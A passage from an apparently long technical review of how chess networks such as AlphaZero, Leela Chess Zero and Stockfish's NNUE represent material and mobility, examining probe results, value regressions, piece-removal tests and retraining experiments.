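The result for piece counts makes the rise in mobility harder to interpret. Mobility correlates with material, so some of the rise could occur because material becomes easier for the sparse probe to read as training goes on.

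The evidence that AlphaZero works out what the pieces can do is cleaner. Probes for whether the side to move is in check, and whether it can capture the enemy queen, become more accurate over the first several blocks of the trained network. Both depend much more on which lines are open and which pieces block them than on who has more material. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the early layers compute possible moves. These moves provide much of the information required to compute mobility, though the network doesn't have to add them up into a single score as Stockfish does.

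The only r² they state in the text is for Stockfish's total score. It exceeds 0.75 after 10 blocks, from 64,000 training steps onward. An r² of 0.75 means a correlation of about 0.87 between prediction and label, with a typical error half as large as the label's standard deviation. The r² is very low early in training, starts to climb substantially after 16,000 steps and levels off at 128,000.

The probe's success on the total doesn't show that it would succeed on each component, because a layer can represent a sum that includes material, mobility and king safety without representing them separately. The probe for Stockfish's total may also be reading a partly computed version of AlphaZero's own estimate of who is winning, since two good evaluations of a position will often agree. The value head computes the final estimate from the last block in two short steps. However, the probe scored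 highest at block 10, so this can't be the whole explanation unless the later blocks refine the estimate in ways that take it further from Stockfish's.

### The fall in later layers

The preprint reports that in well-trained networks, the probe scores for threats, imbalance and what it calls "piece count difference" peak at an early layer and then drop steeply. Taken at face value, the last result contradicts the finding that a difference in piece counts is easier to read from deeper layers.

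The contradiction comes from the name. In the text, the label is *material_t_mg*, the difference between the two sides' Stockfish material scores, using middlegame values. The plot's caption also describes it as Stockfish's material score. The plain piece count is a separate label with its own plot in the appendix. As suspected above, McGrath and colleagues note that Stockfish's score includes terms that depend on the position as well as on the piece counts.

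The journal version has a similar problem in two captions that use the term "material score". According to one of them, the score becomes less predictable from later layers after 100,000 training steps. The matching caption in the preprint is about imbalance, and the journal article's text also cites this group of plots for its claim about imbalance, so the word "imbalance" was probably left out of the journal caption by mistake.

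With the names sorted out, the results for the trained network are:

| Label | Early blocks | Late blocks |
|---|---|---|
| One side's piece count | High | High |
| Difference in piece counts | Rising | Readable from few activations |
| Stockfish's material score | Peak | Much lower |
| Imbalance | Peak | Not readable after block 20 |
| Threats | Peak | Much lower |
| Stockfish's total score | Rising to r² above 0.75 by block 10 | No higher than at block 10 |

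McGrath and colleagues suggest that the fall may occur because the network uses the information and then discards it, or because it keeps the information in a non-linear form that a linear probe can't recover. The policy and value heads receive only the output of block 20, so if imbalance is gone by then, it can affect the move or the evaluation only through other quantities that earlier blocks computed from it. The heads could still use imbalance if it remains in non-linear form, since each contains a non-linear step.

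They favor the view that these labels are intermediate results, useful to later layers but not fed directly into the outputs. The probes support this only partly, since they show that the labels become harder to read in later layers but not that any later layer uses them. Imbalance, for example, consists mostly of products of piece counts. A layer that adds up pieces and sets negative values to zero may make such products easier to approximate, even if no later layer uses them.

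#### What the penalty may hide

The information could also remain linear but spread over more activations, where the L1 penalty prevents the probe from collecting it. A simplified case shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a label has variance 1, and a layer holds it as k uncorrelated parts of equal variance that add up to the label exactly. A probe without a penalty gives each part a weight of 1 and reaches r² = 1. With the penalty λ, the best weight for each part is

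weight = 1 − λk/2, or 0 if this is negative

and, as long as the weight is above 0,

r² = 1 − (λk/2)²

The smallest and largest values of λ that McGrath and colleagues tried for numerical labels give these scores:

| Activations sharing the label (k) | r² at λ = 0.003 | r² at λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| 200 | 0.91 | 0 |
| 600 | 0.19 | 0 |

The label is fully and linearly present in every row. Real activations are correlated and differ in size, so they would give different numbers. If the activations in this example were ten times larger, the probe could use weights a tenth as large, and the penalty would matter much less. Unless researchers first put all layers on a common scale, the same λ can penalize the probe heavily at one layer and lightly at another.

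Some of AlphaZero's results suggest that the sparsity penalty made the probe miss information in the network. The probe does poorly on Stockfish's threats score, which sums threats across the board, but well on specific threats such as a capturable queen or a checkmate in one move. McGrath and colleagues say possible reasons include a distributed representation and a difference in how AlphaZero and Stockfish value threats. Labels about pawns also tend to score badly, and they point out that sparsity may lower these scores most because there are more pawns on the board than other pieces.

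A ridge probe would help separate these explanations. If it scored as well on the late blocks as on the early ones, the information would have spread out without becoming non-linear. If its score fell too, a small non-linear probe could be used to test whether the information was still there in non-linear form.

#### Why the plain count survives

None of this explains why Stockfish's material score becomes harder to read in later blocks while the plain difference in piece counts stays readable. The square bonuses are a plausible cause. Most positions in games between competent players have equal or nearly equal material, so the bonuses can account for much of the variation in Stockfish's score. AlphaZero does not need Stockfish's bonus for a knight on e5 once it has computed its own evaluation of the knight. If later blocks drop the bonuses and keep the count, probes would predict Stockfish's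 score less accurately but still predict the plain count just as well. Probing for the bonuses separately, with the piece values subtracted, would test this.

McGrath and colleagues conclude from this drop that inspecting only a network's last layer, as researchers often do, would have missed information that is easy to read from AlphaZero's earlier layers.

### The largest errors

An r² of 0.75 leaves a quarter of the variance unexplained. McGrath and colleagues examined the largest errors of the probe for Stockfish's total score at its best point, block 10 after a million training steps. They looked at the test positions with errors above the 99.95th percentile, about 15 of the 30,000. In 12 of these, the probe's prediction was more favorable to White than Stockfish's score was, and White could capture Black's queen as part of an exchange.

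They suggest this is because the two programs search differently. AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to evaluate positions where one side has just captured and the other is about to recapture. Stockfish searches further when an exchange is under way, so its evaluation function doesn't have to account for the recapture.

If Black's queen has just taken White's queen on d1 and White's rook can recapture, White is 9 points behind by the conventional count, and Stockfish's evaluation function scores the position accordingly. The recapture will level the material, so a network trained to predict the result should rate the position as about even. A probe that reads the network correctly will then disagree with the label by the value of a queen, so what looks like a probe error may well be an accurate reading of the network.

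This is still a hypothesis and rests on a few extreme cases. Squaring the errors gives these cases extra weight, but not enough to explain most of the missing variance. An error of 9 pawns adds 81 to the sum of squared errors, so 15 such errors add 1,215. If the other positions had a typical error of one pawn, they would add about 30,000, and the 15 extreme ones would account for only about 4% of the total. Exchanges of rooks, bishops and knights are more common than exchanges of queens and would produce smaller errors of the same kind, but how much they contribute is unknown.

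The same disagreement could contribute to the fall in the material scores, if AlphaZero's later blocks represent the material left after the captures. Checkmate threats also require looking a move ahead, and probes for them keep improving throughout the network, which fits this idea. But the plain piece-count difference stays readable in the later layers, even though pending captures should affect that label just as much.

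### Training AlphaZero again

McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero a second time from different random weights and repeated the probes. They report that the results were stable, even though other aspects of AlphaZero's play changed between runs. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, Black has two main replies on the third move that experts consider about equally good. Of four training runs, two ended with 86% and 89% of the probability on one reply, and two with 89% and 93% on the other.

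The second run makes it unlikely that the plots are due to chance in the starting weights. Both runs used the same kind of probe and the same labels, so comparing them can't reveal a problem with the method. Other groups can't check the original network because DeepMind hasn't released the weights.

### Smaller boards and an open network

Hammersborg and Strümke (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, made the experiment practical by using smaller boards. They trained one network on a 4×5 board and another on a 6×6 board, using 25,000 and 200,000 games of self-play respectively, compared with what they report as an estimated 44 million for AlphaZero. There are no archives of expert games for such boards, so they took positions from games between their own checkpoints, with some randomness added to the moves. For each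 of four yes/no labels, they collected 250,000 "yes" positions and 250,000 "no" positions, and they fitted L1-penalized probes with λ = 0.01. With random labels, the probes scored about zero at every layer.

One of the four labels concerns material. Hammersborg and Strümke define it in their list of labels as having more pieces than the opponent, but elsewhere they describe it as comparing the value of the pieces, or as having a "significant" advantage. These definitions aren't equivalent, since a player with a rook against two pawns has fewer pieces but is ahead in value.

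On the 4×5 board, material advantage became readable first, followed by a threat to the opponent's queen at about 30 rounds of training and a threat of checkmate at about 50. Hammersborg and Strümke attribute this order to near-random play at the start of training. At that stage, the side with more pieces controls more squares and is more likely to give checkmate by chance, so material is a simple and useful predictor of the winner.

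On the 6×6 board, probes could already read material advantage from the untrained network. Hammersborg and Strümke attribute this to the network's larger size and to its residual connections, which pass the input along from layer to layer. The 4×5 network has no such connections, so some of the improvement during its training may come from learning to preserve the piece counts that random layers scramble.

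The 6×6 result differs from AlphaZero's, where the piece-count difference became readable only with training. The smaller board could explain some of the difference between the results. With 36 squares instead of 64, a piece of a given type stands on any one square more often, so the L1 penalty reduces the weight for that square less. Randomness in the moves probably also produced more lopsided positions than human games contain, and a probe can classify those from a few pieces.

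None of the four labels measures mobility. The closest is whether the side to move is in check, which sharply limits the available moves. The 6×6 network represented check more and more clearly as training went on. Probes found only a weak representation of check in the 4×5 network throughout training, even though it learned to draw almost every game, which is the correct result with best play. Hammersborg and Strümke think this is because only a small share of moves is legal on such a small board, whether or not the side to move is in check.

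A year later, Hammersborg and Strümke (2023) moved to the full board in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*. They probed a family of networks from the open-source project Leela Chess Zero, which have nearly the same structure as AlphaZero's. They tested 12 checkpoints at each of the 20 blocks, using eight yes/no labels and a random one, and found patterns very similar to AlphaZero's. For each probe they tried penalties of 0.01 and 0.001 and reported the better score. The smaller penalty is a tenth of the lowest that McGrath and colleagues used for yes/no labels, so it leaves the probe freer to use information from many activations.

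The labels again included having more pieces than the opponent, but not mobility. These experiments therefore repeat AlphaZero's results for a simplified form of material and for some of the threats that active pieces create. The evidence for the rise in mobility at about 32,000 steps comes from AlphaZero's own two training runs.

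## AlphaZero: how far material and mobility account for its evaluation

The probes don't show whether AlphaZero's evaluation rises with material or mobility, so McGrath and colleagues ran a second regression that predicts the value head's output from the concept scores.

### The regression

The value head outputs a number v between −1, a certain loss for the player to move, and 1, a certain win. A v of 0.2 corresponds to an expected score of 60%. The regression predicts v with

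v̂ = tanh(w·c + b)

Here c is the list of concept scores for a position, w holds one weight per concept, and b is a constant. The tanh function maps any number to a value between −1 and 1 and is also the last step in the value head. McGrath and colleagues fitted the regression separately for each checkpoint, with 100,000 positions for training and 30,000 for testing.

Because tanh flattens out at both ends, an extra pawn matters less to a player who is already far ahead. Suppose that material is the only concept, b is 0, and the weight is 0.2 per point (an invented figure):

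| Lead in points | v̂ | v̂ with one more pawn | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.07 |
| 9 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.02 |

In general, a small change in a concept changes v̂ by that change times w × (1 − v̂²), where w is the concept's weight. The factor in brackets is the same for every concept, so the regression trades concepts off at a fixed rate. If a certain gain in mobility makes up for a pawn in one position, it does so in all of them. A network can give activity more weight when the enemy king is exposed, but this regression would only find an average weight.

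The weights minimize the mean absolute error between v̂ and v. McGrath and colleagues chose this over squared error, which systematically underestimated the piece weights. They don't explain the underestimate, but pending captures may be the cause. Suppose a player is a rook ahead in ten positions. The network outputs 0.9 in eight of them and 0 in the other two, where the opponent is about to win the rook back. The single prediction that minimizes squared error is the mean, 0.72, while the one that minimizes absolute error is the median, 0.9. With b at 0, the rook's weight would be 0.91 using the mean and 1.47 using the median.

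### Piece values

The first version of the regression had five inputs: the differences in pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens between the player to move and the opponent. It used only positions where at least one of these differences was not zero. When all five are zero, the regression predicts the same v̂ for every position, so it can't explain any differences in AlphaZero's evaluation of them.

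After 128,000 training steps, the weights settle near the conventional piece values. McGrath and colleagues plot them relative to the pawn's weight, averaged over three training runs, but don't list the numbers.

Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues had already used the same formula in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), except that they predicted the results of AlphaZero's games against itself instead of the value head's output. With a pawn worth 1, they obtained 3.05 for a knight, 3.33 for a bishop, 5.63 for a rook and 9.5 for a queen. They caution against treating these values as a gold standard, because the games were fast and don't reflect the variety or length of human games.

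That regression doesn't use the value head, yet it also gives roughly conventional piece values. Any evaluation that predicts results well should therefore produce similar weights, regardless of how it works internally. The piece weights are good evidence that AlphaZero learned how much material matters, but they would hardly distinguish it from another strong program.

The weights also reflect some activity, because in a regression on piece counts, a rook's weight includes the value of the mobility it brings. That value depends partly on what the rules let a piece do. Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues found that estimated piece values stayed similar when they banned castling or made stalemate a win, but were quite different in variants that gave pawns more ways to move.

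### When mobility gains weight

McGrath and colleagues examined mobility separately by fitting a second version with six phase-adjusted Stockfish scores: material, mobility, king safety, threats, space and imbalance. They divided each score by its standard deviation, so each weight is the change in w·c when its score rises by one standard deviation.

The preprint and the journal version describe the timing differently:

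| Score | Preprint | Journal version |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Gains weight from 16,000 steps | Differs significantly from zero at 2,000 steps |
| Mobility, king safety, threats | Gain weight from 32,000 steps | Significant only after 8,000 steps; substantial increase from 32,000 |
| Space | Low weight, late in training | Significant at 2,000 steps |
| Imbalance | Small negative weight | Slight weight at 32,000 steps, then about zero |

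The two accounts are mostly consistent, because a weight can differ reliably from zero long before it is large. Material can therefore be significant at 2,000 steps and still matter little until 16,000. The same could be true of space, if its weight is small but consistent early on and grows later. In both accounts, material becomes important before mobility.

The increase at 32,000 steps coincides with the sharp rise in the probe scores for mobility, king safety and threats. One would expect this if the network began to compute these quantities and base its evaluation on them. But AlphaZero was improving in many ways at the time, and a general improvement could have caused both increases.

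Weights can also grow because the network becomes more confident. If training doubled w·c in every position, all the weights would double, but their relative importance would stay the same. Dividing each weight by material's weight would remove this effect. Growing confidence can't explain why material came first, though, since it would raise all the weights together.

Neither version's text reports an r² or a test error for these regressions. A concept can have a sizable weight even if most of the variation in v comes from something else, so the experiment shows that AlphaZero's evaluation tends to rise with both material and mobility, but not how much of the evaluation they explain. The most useful figures would be the test error with material alone and the error after adding mobility.

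### Kramnik's reading of the games

Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007 and a co-author of the study, examined games from the same period of training. He received 100 games from each of three matches between checkpoints and wrote down his impressions before he saw the other results.

In the first match, the 32,000-step version won all 100 games against the 16,000-step version. Kramnik found that the earlier version evaluated material only crudely. It misjudged material in complex positions, which led to bad exchanges and lost games. The later version valued the pieces soundly.

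The 64,000-step version then beat the 32,000-step version with 79 wins, 20 draws and one loss. Kramnik thought the main difference was king safety in unbalanced positions. The weaker version underestimated its opponent's attacks and long-term sacrifices, and overestimated its own attacks. At 128,000 steps, AlphaZero was much better at telling which attacks would work. It sometimes accepted material that the 64,000-step version had sacrificed for an attack, defended well and won with the extra material. McGrath and colleagues give the score of the match between these two versions as 52 wins, 20 draws and 8 losses. That adds up to 80 games, compared with 100 in the earlier match, so at least one of the figures must be wrong.

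Kramnik's account matches the regression in that material comes first and king safety later. It is weaker evidence about mobility because he doesn't single it out. McGrath and colleagues group king safety, attack and defense together as "issues around mobility", but Stockfish scores mobility and king safety separately. The games also depend on AlphaZero's policy head and search, not just its value head.

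Kramnik also suggested that AlphaZero learns tactics before positional play, which includes much of what players mean by activity. To test this, McGrath and colleagues had the checkpoints play 1,000 games from ten tactical openings and 1,000 from ten positional ones:

| Match | Openings | Later version won | Drawn | Lost | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 vs. 64,000 steps | Tactical | 82.3% | 13.6% | 4.1% | 365 |
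| 32,000 vs. 64,000 steps | Positional | 76.6% | 22.2% | 1.2% | 343 |
| 64,000 vs. 128,000 steps | Tactical | 53.7% | 33.8% | 12.5% | 152 |
| 64,000 vs. 128,000 steps | Positional | 37.8% | 58.4% | 3.8% | 123 |

In both matches, the later version gained more Elo in the tactical openings, which McGrath and colleagues call circumstantial evidence for Kramnik's idea. Even that is doubtful, because positional openings lead to more draws, and draws pull the score toward 50% however much a player has improved. Excluding draws, the 128,000-step version won 81% of the second match's games in the tactical openings and 91% in the positional ones. By that measure, it had improved more in positional play.

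### What the weights can't show

The regression could produce a positive weight on mobility even if AlphaZero's network did not use mobility at all, so the weight may not measure how much AlphaZero adds for active pieces.

Suppose a network evaluates positions only by material, but its measure of material differs somewhat from Stockfish's, perhaps because it allows for pending captures. Say that its measure has a correlation of 0.9 with Stockfish's material score and 0.7 with mobility, and that the two labels are correlated only through the network's measure, at 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. For standardized scores, a linear regression then gives

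weight on material = (0.9 − 0.7 × 0.63) / (1 − 0.63²) = 0.76

weight on mobility = (0.7 − 0.9 × 0.63) / (1 − 0.63²) = 0.22

Mobility gets a weight because it helps correct the imperfect material label. Similarly, an input that correlates with a score left out of the regression may get some of the weight that score would have had. Stockfish's scores for passed pawns and pawn structure, for example, aren't among the six inputs.

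Overlap between imbalance and material can make the weight on imbalance negative even though positions with a higher imbalance score tend to have better evaluations. Suppose that imbalance has a correlation of 0.3 with the evaluation and 0.5 with material, and that material has a correlation of 0.8 with the evaluation. The weight on imbalance is then (0.3 − 0.8 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.5²) = −0.13. So the small negative weight in the preprint doesn't show that AlphaZero gives lower evaluations to positions with a good combination of pieces.

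McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their methods measure correlation, not causation, and that a network may represent some other quantity that correlates with the human concept. Even if material and mobility closely fit AlphaZero's evaluations, the network might not compute a separate score for either. Both help to predict who wins, so the evaluations of a network that predicts winners well will correlate with both. The network might, for example, recognize thousands of specific patterns of attack and defense and combine those.

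A useful control would be to fit the same six scores to the results of the games and to the evaluations of other strong programs. If mobility had a much higher weight in the fit to AlphaZero's evaluations than in these other fits, the difference would reflect how AlphaZero evaluates positions, not just how chess works.

### Changing the position

A more direct approach is to change something on the board and see how the evaluation changes. Researchers did this before AlphaZero. David, Netanyahu and Wolf (2016), in *DeepChess*, used positions from games between chess programs to train a network to compare two positions and pick the one from a game that White won. They left out positions where the next move was a capture, since the resulting material lead usually disappears with the recapture.

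David and colleagues tested what the network had learned with pairs of nearly identical positions that differed by a missing piece or by a feature such as piece mobility, king safety or a bishop pair. They report that the network had learned all the basic piece values and handled the subtler features well. In many cases it chose a position with attacking chances over one with an extra pawn or two. They don't say how many pairs they tried or how often the network chose correctly, so the result is hard to compare with others.

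If a network only picks the better of two positions, without giving the size of the difference, a researcher could still measure the value of activity by adding pawns to the less active side until the network picks the other position.

A numerical evaluation gives the size of the change directly. In *PAWN*, Tang, Davulcu and colleagues (2026) removed pieces one at a time from positions in grandmaster games and recorded the change in Stockfish 17's evaluation. One of their two datasets has about 12 million of these values from 533,540 positions. The table compares this dataset's median values, relative to a pawn, with the others. The last row shows the effect of removing one piece, at its conventional value, from a level position, using the invented weight of 0.2 from earlier.

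| Method | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional values | 3 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Regression on AlphaZero's games | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 |
| Removal, Stockfish 17 | 3.29 | 3.54 | 3.77 | 5.14 |
| Removal, tanh example | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.9 | 4.8 |

Removing pieces one at a time and measuring the change in Stockfish's evaluation gives values for rooks and queens that are far too low. Tang and colleagues suggest that this is because recent versions tie the evaluation to the chances of winning, drawing and losing. A player who has given up a knight's worth of material is already losing, so further losses lower the evaluation by less. The tanh example shows the same pattern, though the close match for rooks and queens is partly coincidence, since Stockfish's score is not capped at 1. The regressions avoid the problem because they add up the piece values before applying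 tanh.

Removing a piece also shows how much its value depends on its position. Tang and colleagues trained a network to predict the removal values and applied it to two positions with a black bishop on g7. The bishop's predicted value was 4.53 pawns when White's pawns on d4, e5 and f4 blocked it, and 9.50 when it had an open diagonal and supported an attack. The network's average error was about 0.65 pawns, so the gap is probably real, but the positions differ in more than the bishop's freedom. Removing one piece at a time also does not account for how the loss changes the value of the remaining pieces.

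A test of activity should therefore keep the same pieces on the board and change only how freely they can move. In the earlier example, moving Black's pawn from e7 to e6 frees the bishop on f8. A researcher could run both positions through a value head and compare the outputs. The move also changes the pawn structure, so the test would need many pairs of positions, with pieces freed in different ways.

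## Stockfish's neural network: probe accuracy compared with playing strength

Editing positions can show how an evaluation responds to material or activity, but not how much a program's playing strength depends on either. A researcher can measure that by training a network without a concept and having it play against a normally trained one. AlphaZero takes too much computing power to retrain for each concept. Pálsson reports in his doctoral thesis, *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents* (2024), that Stockfish's network trains in about 12 hours on one desktop graphics card. He and his supervisor, Yngvi Björnsson, used this network to test whether the concepts that probes detect most accurately also matter most for winning games.

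### A wide first layer and eight small sub-networks

Stockfish's network is an NNUE, or "efficiently updatable neural network", a design that came from shogi (Japanese chess) programs. Each input combines the square of one side's king with the type and square of a piece, for example "my king is on g1 and an enemy bishop is on f8". For Stockfish 14, the Chessprogramming wiki gives 11 × 64 × 64 = 45,056 such inputs per side. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20210815-1005* (2021) records a later change that halves this number to 22,528 by mirroring the board when necessary so that the king is always on files e to h. In any position, about one input per piece on the board is 1, and the rest are 0.

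The first layer turns each side's inputs into 1,024 weighted sums. When a pawn moves, one input per side switches off and another switches on, so the engine can subtract one set of weights and add another instead of recomputing the whole layer. cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (2021) describes this shortcut for an older version with 256 sums per side. The shortcut allows the first layer to be wide without slowing the engine too much. The later layers are small because the engine must recompute them for every position. In the August 2021 version, the two sides' 2,048 sums feed into a layer with only 8 outputs.

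All positions share the first layer, but there are eight sub-networks after it, each with its own weights. The number of pieces on the board, n, determines which one the engine uses:

k = (n − 1) / 4, rounded down

The game starts with n = 32 pieces, so k = 7. The earlier example with a rook against a bishop has 11 pieces, so k = 2. Probing inside the sub-networks therefore requires separate probes for each range of piece counts, with less data for each. Pálsson and Björnsson avoided this by probing before the network splits.

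### A direct path for material

The first layer also computes eight extra sums per side that skip the sub-networks and go directly to the output. Each works like a table of piece values that depend on the squares of the piece and the king. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, their purpose is to help the network learn unbalanced material. In outline:

evaluation = direct sum + output of sub-network k

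Pálsson and Björnsson describe this path in Stockfish 14.1, but their main experiment used 15.1. The path is almost certainly in that version too, because it still exists in later code. The Stockfish source file *nnue architecture* defines eight direct sums for both a large and a small network. The release notes for Stockfish 16.1 present the small network as new, which suggests that the file is from that version or later.

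Material can therefore reach the evaluation without passing through the activations that Pálsson and Björnsson probed. The evaluation could still depend on material even if a probe failed to find it in those activations, and erasing it from them would leave the direct sum intact.

The direct sum is linear in the inputs, so it can't capture most of mobility. If the network accounts for blocked lines, it has to do so in the sub-networks or in the non-linear step before them.

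### Probes on Stockfish 14.1

In their first study, *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (2023), Pálsson and Björnsson used Stockfish 14.1 because it could run either its network or the old hand-written evaluation. Stockfish's developers removed the hand-written evaluation in version 16.1 according to the release notes, or one release earlier according to the wiki.

The researchers took 100,000 positions from a dataset generated by Leela Chess Zero and used the sub-scores from Stockfish's hand-written evaluation as labels. They fitted ridge probes to the network's input and to the activations after the first hidden layer, with five-fold cross-validation. In the hidden layer, r² was highest for material and lowest for threats and king safety, with mobility in between. They plotted the r² values but didn't list them.

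All eight labels scored higher after the first layer than on the input. The gains ranged from a slight improvement for space to a more than quadrupled r² for "winnable", a Stockfish score that adjusts the evaluation for endings that are hard to win, such as those with bishops on opposite colors. Pálsson and Björnsson interpret the general rise as the network learning to represent these concepts.

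The rise is weaker evidence than it looks because the first layer is linear. If it computes Wx + c from the input x, a linear probe on its output gives

w·(Wx + c) + b = (Wᵀw)·x + (w·c + b)

which is also a linear function of x. So the best linear probe on the input must be at least as good as the best one on the layer. The layer can only do better if the probe reads it after the non-linear clipping step, or if the input probe had too little data to find its best weights.

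Too little data is a likely explanation. With 20 pieces on the board, a typical input equals 1 in about 0.09% of positions (20/22,528), or about 70 of the 80,000 in each training split, and many inputs would never equal 1. The probe has to learn the value of a knight on e5 separately for each king square. The first layer has already learned to combine these cases, from far more positions than the probe had. Its output is a more convenient summary of the board, but that doesn't mean the layer computes which squares the pieces can reach. A probe on the 768 plain piece inputs would have been a fairer baseline.

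Pálsson and Björnsson also fitted the probes separately for each of the eight ranges of piece counts. Material was easy to read in all of them. Passed pawns and "winnable" became easier to read as pieces left the board. King safety and threats generally scored low, though somewhat better early in the game and again with five to eight pieces left.

### Comparison with the hand-written evaluation

Pálsson and Björnsson fitted a regression predicting the network's evaluation from Stockfish's 13 hand-written sub-scores to see which concepts correlate with it, much as McGrath and colleagues had done for AlphaZero. They divided the resulting r² among the sub-scores using Shapley values. A sub-score's Shapley value is the average increase in r² when it is added to the regression, over all possible orders of adding the sub-scores.

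Suppose material alone has an r² of 0.60, mobility alone 0.30, and both together 0.65 (invented numbers). Material adds 0.60 if it comes first and 0.35 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.475. Mobility adds 0.30 if it comes first and 0.05 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.175. The two values add up to 0.65, the r² of both together.

The table shows their results for the eight scores they also probed. The last two columns give each score's share of the total over all 13 scores.

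| Score | Network | Hand-written | Share, network | Share, hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.412 | 0.573 | 55% | 57% |
| Winnable | 0.187 | 0.147 | 25% | 15% |
| Passed pawns | 0.055 | 0.045 | 7.3% | 4.5% |
| Imbalance | 0.040 | 0.076 | 5.3% | 7.6% |
| Mobility | 0.023 | 0.035 | 3.1% | 3.5% |
| King safety | 0.019 | 0.086 | 2.5% | 8.6% |
| Threats | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.5% | 1.2% |
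| Space | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.3% | 0.8% |

Pálsson and Björnsson conclude that the network puts less weight on material than the hand-written evaluation does, and more on dynamic concepts such as passed pawns. The shares support only the claim about dynamic concepts. Material's Shapley value is lower for the network mainly because the old scores explain less of the network's evaluation overall. Material's share of what they do explain is nearly the same. The same is true of mobility. Winnable has the largest increase, but it isn't purely dynamic because it depends partly on material.

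Mobility has a small Shapley value for both evaluations. Each score comes first in one thirteenth of the orders in which scores are added, so mobility alone can explain at most about 13 × 0.023 = 0.30 of the variance in the network's evaluation. These values also depend on the positions in the dataset, and mobility would probably have a larger share if all positions had equal material.

It isn't clear how much of the network's evaluation the 13 scores explain in total. Pálsson and Björnsson give an r² of less than 0.5 for the network, but their Shapley values for it add up to 0.75. Shapley values should add up to the total r², and theirs do add up to 1.00 for the hand-written evaluation, which is the sum of the scores. The network's r² and Shapley values therefore can't describe the same regression.

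A second regression used piece counts and yes/no features. It gave roughly conventional piece values for both evaluations, slightly higher for the hand-written one and slightly lower for the network. With material held constant, the network gave a better score to the side with the bishop pair, connected rooks or control of an open file. The open-file result is the most direct sign that the network scores active pieces more highly, since a rook on an open file usually has many squares to move to.

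#### King safety and threats

The low scores for king safety could mean that the king's safety has little effect on the network's evaluation, or that the network evaluates it differently from the older hand-written code. To find out, Pálsson and Björnsson looked at positions where the two evaluations disagreed about which side had a clear advantage. The hand-written evaluation often overestimated the danger from a rook or queen that could attack the king immediately, while the network's evaluation of such attacks was more realistic. The network also detected forks and pawn promotions that the hand-written evaluation could find only by searching ahead.

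Because these examples were chosen by hand, they don't show how often the network is right, but they do make it unlikely that the network ignores king safety. McGrath and colleagues suggested that AlphaZero recognizes threats because it learns to predict moves in addition to results. Stockfish's network has no policy head and still recognizes some threats, so learning to predict moves can't be necessary.

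### Training without a concept

The probes and regressions on version 14.1 don't show whether the network uses the information they detect. Pálsson and Björnsson examined this in 2024 with Stockfish 15.1. They chose six yes/no concepts and trained a separate network for each, leaving out every position in which the concept was present. The training program replaced each skipped position with another, so the batches stayed the same size. This removed at most just under 14% of the dataset.

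Each of these networks then played 9,000 games against a network trained on all the positions, 3,000 each at search depths 14, 15 and 16. The paper measures a concept's importance by the Elo loss.

| Concept | Positions left out of training | Score in the match | Elo loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen advantage | Only one side has a queen | 45.5% | 31.6 ± 3.8 |
| Bishop pair | Only one side has two bishops | 46.9% | 21.7 ± 3.6 |
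| Rook pair | Only one side has two rooks | 48.3% | 11.7 ± 3.4 |
| Knight pair | Only one side has two knights | 48.6% | 10.0 ± 3.8 |
| Opposite-colored bishops | Each side has one bishop, on opposite colors | 49.0% | 6.7 ± 3.3 |
| Five dark-square pawns | Exactly five pawns stand on dark squares | 49.7% | 1.8 ± 3.3 |

The researchers made up the last concept to be irrelevant, and its loss is within the margin of error. The margins are probably 95% intervals, because the one for queen advantage is ±0.54 percentage points in the match score, and the standard error of a score over 9,000 games can't exceed 0.53. They cover luck in the games but not differences between training runs. Two networks trained on the same positions from different random starting weights might also differ by a few Elo points.

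For the probes, Pálsson and Björnsson sampled one million positions from rated games on Lichess. They compared three kinds of probe: ridge, LightGBM (which combines many decision trees), and a neural network with hidden layers of 100 and 10 units. They applied each to the normal network, the retrained networks and an untrained one.

They probed what they call "layer 2". They say only one linear layer comes before the network splits, and that anything deeper than layer 2 comes after the split. Layer 2 is therefore probably the first layer's output after the non-linear step.

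That step matters for these labels because none of the six is a linear function of the piece inputs. For example, a weighted sum can count the queens on the board, but no single cut-off on that count gives the queen advantage label, which is "yes" for one queen and "no" for none or two (leaving aside promoted pawns). The labels also don't record which side has the advantage, so high accuracy means that the layer shows whether the material is unequal in this way, not who is ahead.

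### Bishop pairs and knight pairs

Probe accuracy broadly followed Elo loss at the two extremes, with queen advantage the highest in accuracy and five dark-square pawns the lowest. But accuracy was about equal for the bishop pair and the knight pair, although leaving out the bishop pair lowered playing strength by 21.7 Elo points and leaving out the knight pair by only 10.0. If the margins are 95% intervals, the difference is 11.7 ± 5.2 points, so luck in the games is unlikely to explain it.

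The equal accuracies make sense because knights and bishops enter the first layer in the same way, through inputs that record which piece stands where. A probe can learn to count either type from sums of those inputs. That count depends little on how much the sub-networks then add to the evaluation for a second bishop or a second knight. Chess players have long valued the bishop pair because the two bishops cover both colors of square, but they have seen no similar benefit in two knights.

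When Pálsson and Björnsson retrained the network without positions that had a bishop-pair advantage, probes for that advantage became noticeably less accurate. The same happened with queen advantage. Accuracy changed little for less important concepts, including the knight pair. So training on positions with a bishop-pair advantage changes the layer in a way that makes the advantage easier to read, which does not happen with the knight pair.

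### How well accuracy predicts Elo loss

Pálsson and Björnsson correlated Elo loss with three probe measures: accuracy on the normal network, the drop in accuracy after retraining without the concept, and the gain in accuracy over an untrained network.

| Probe | Accuracy | Drop after retraining | Gain over untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Decision trees | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
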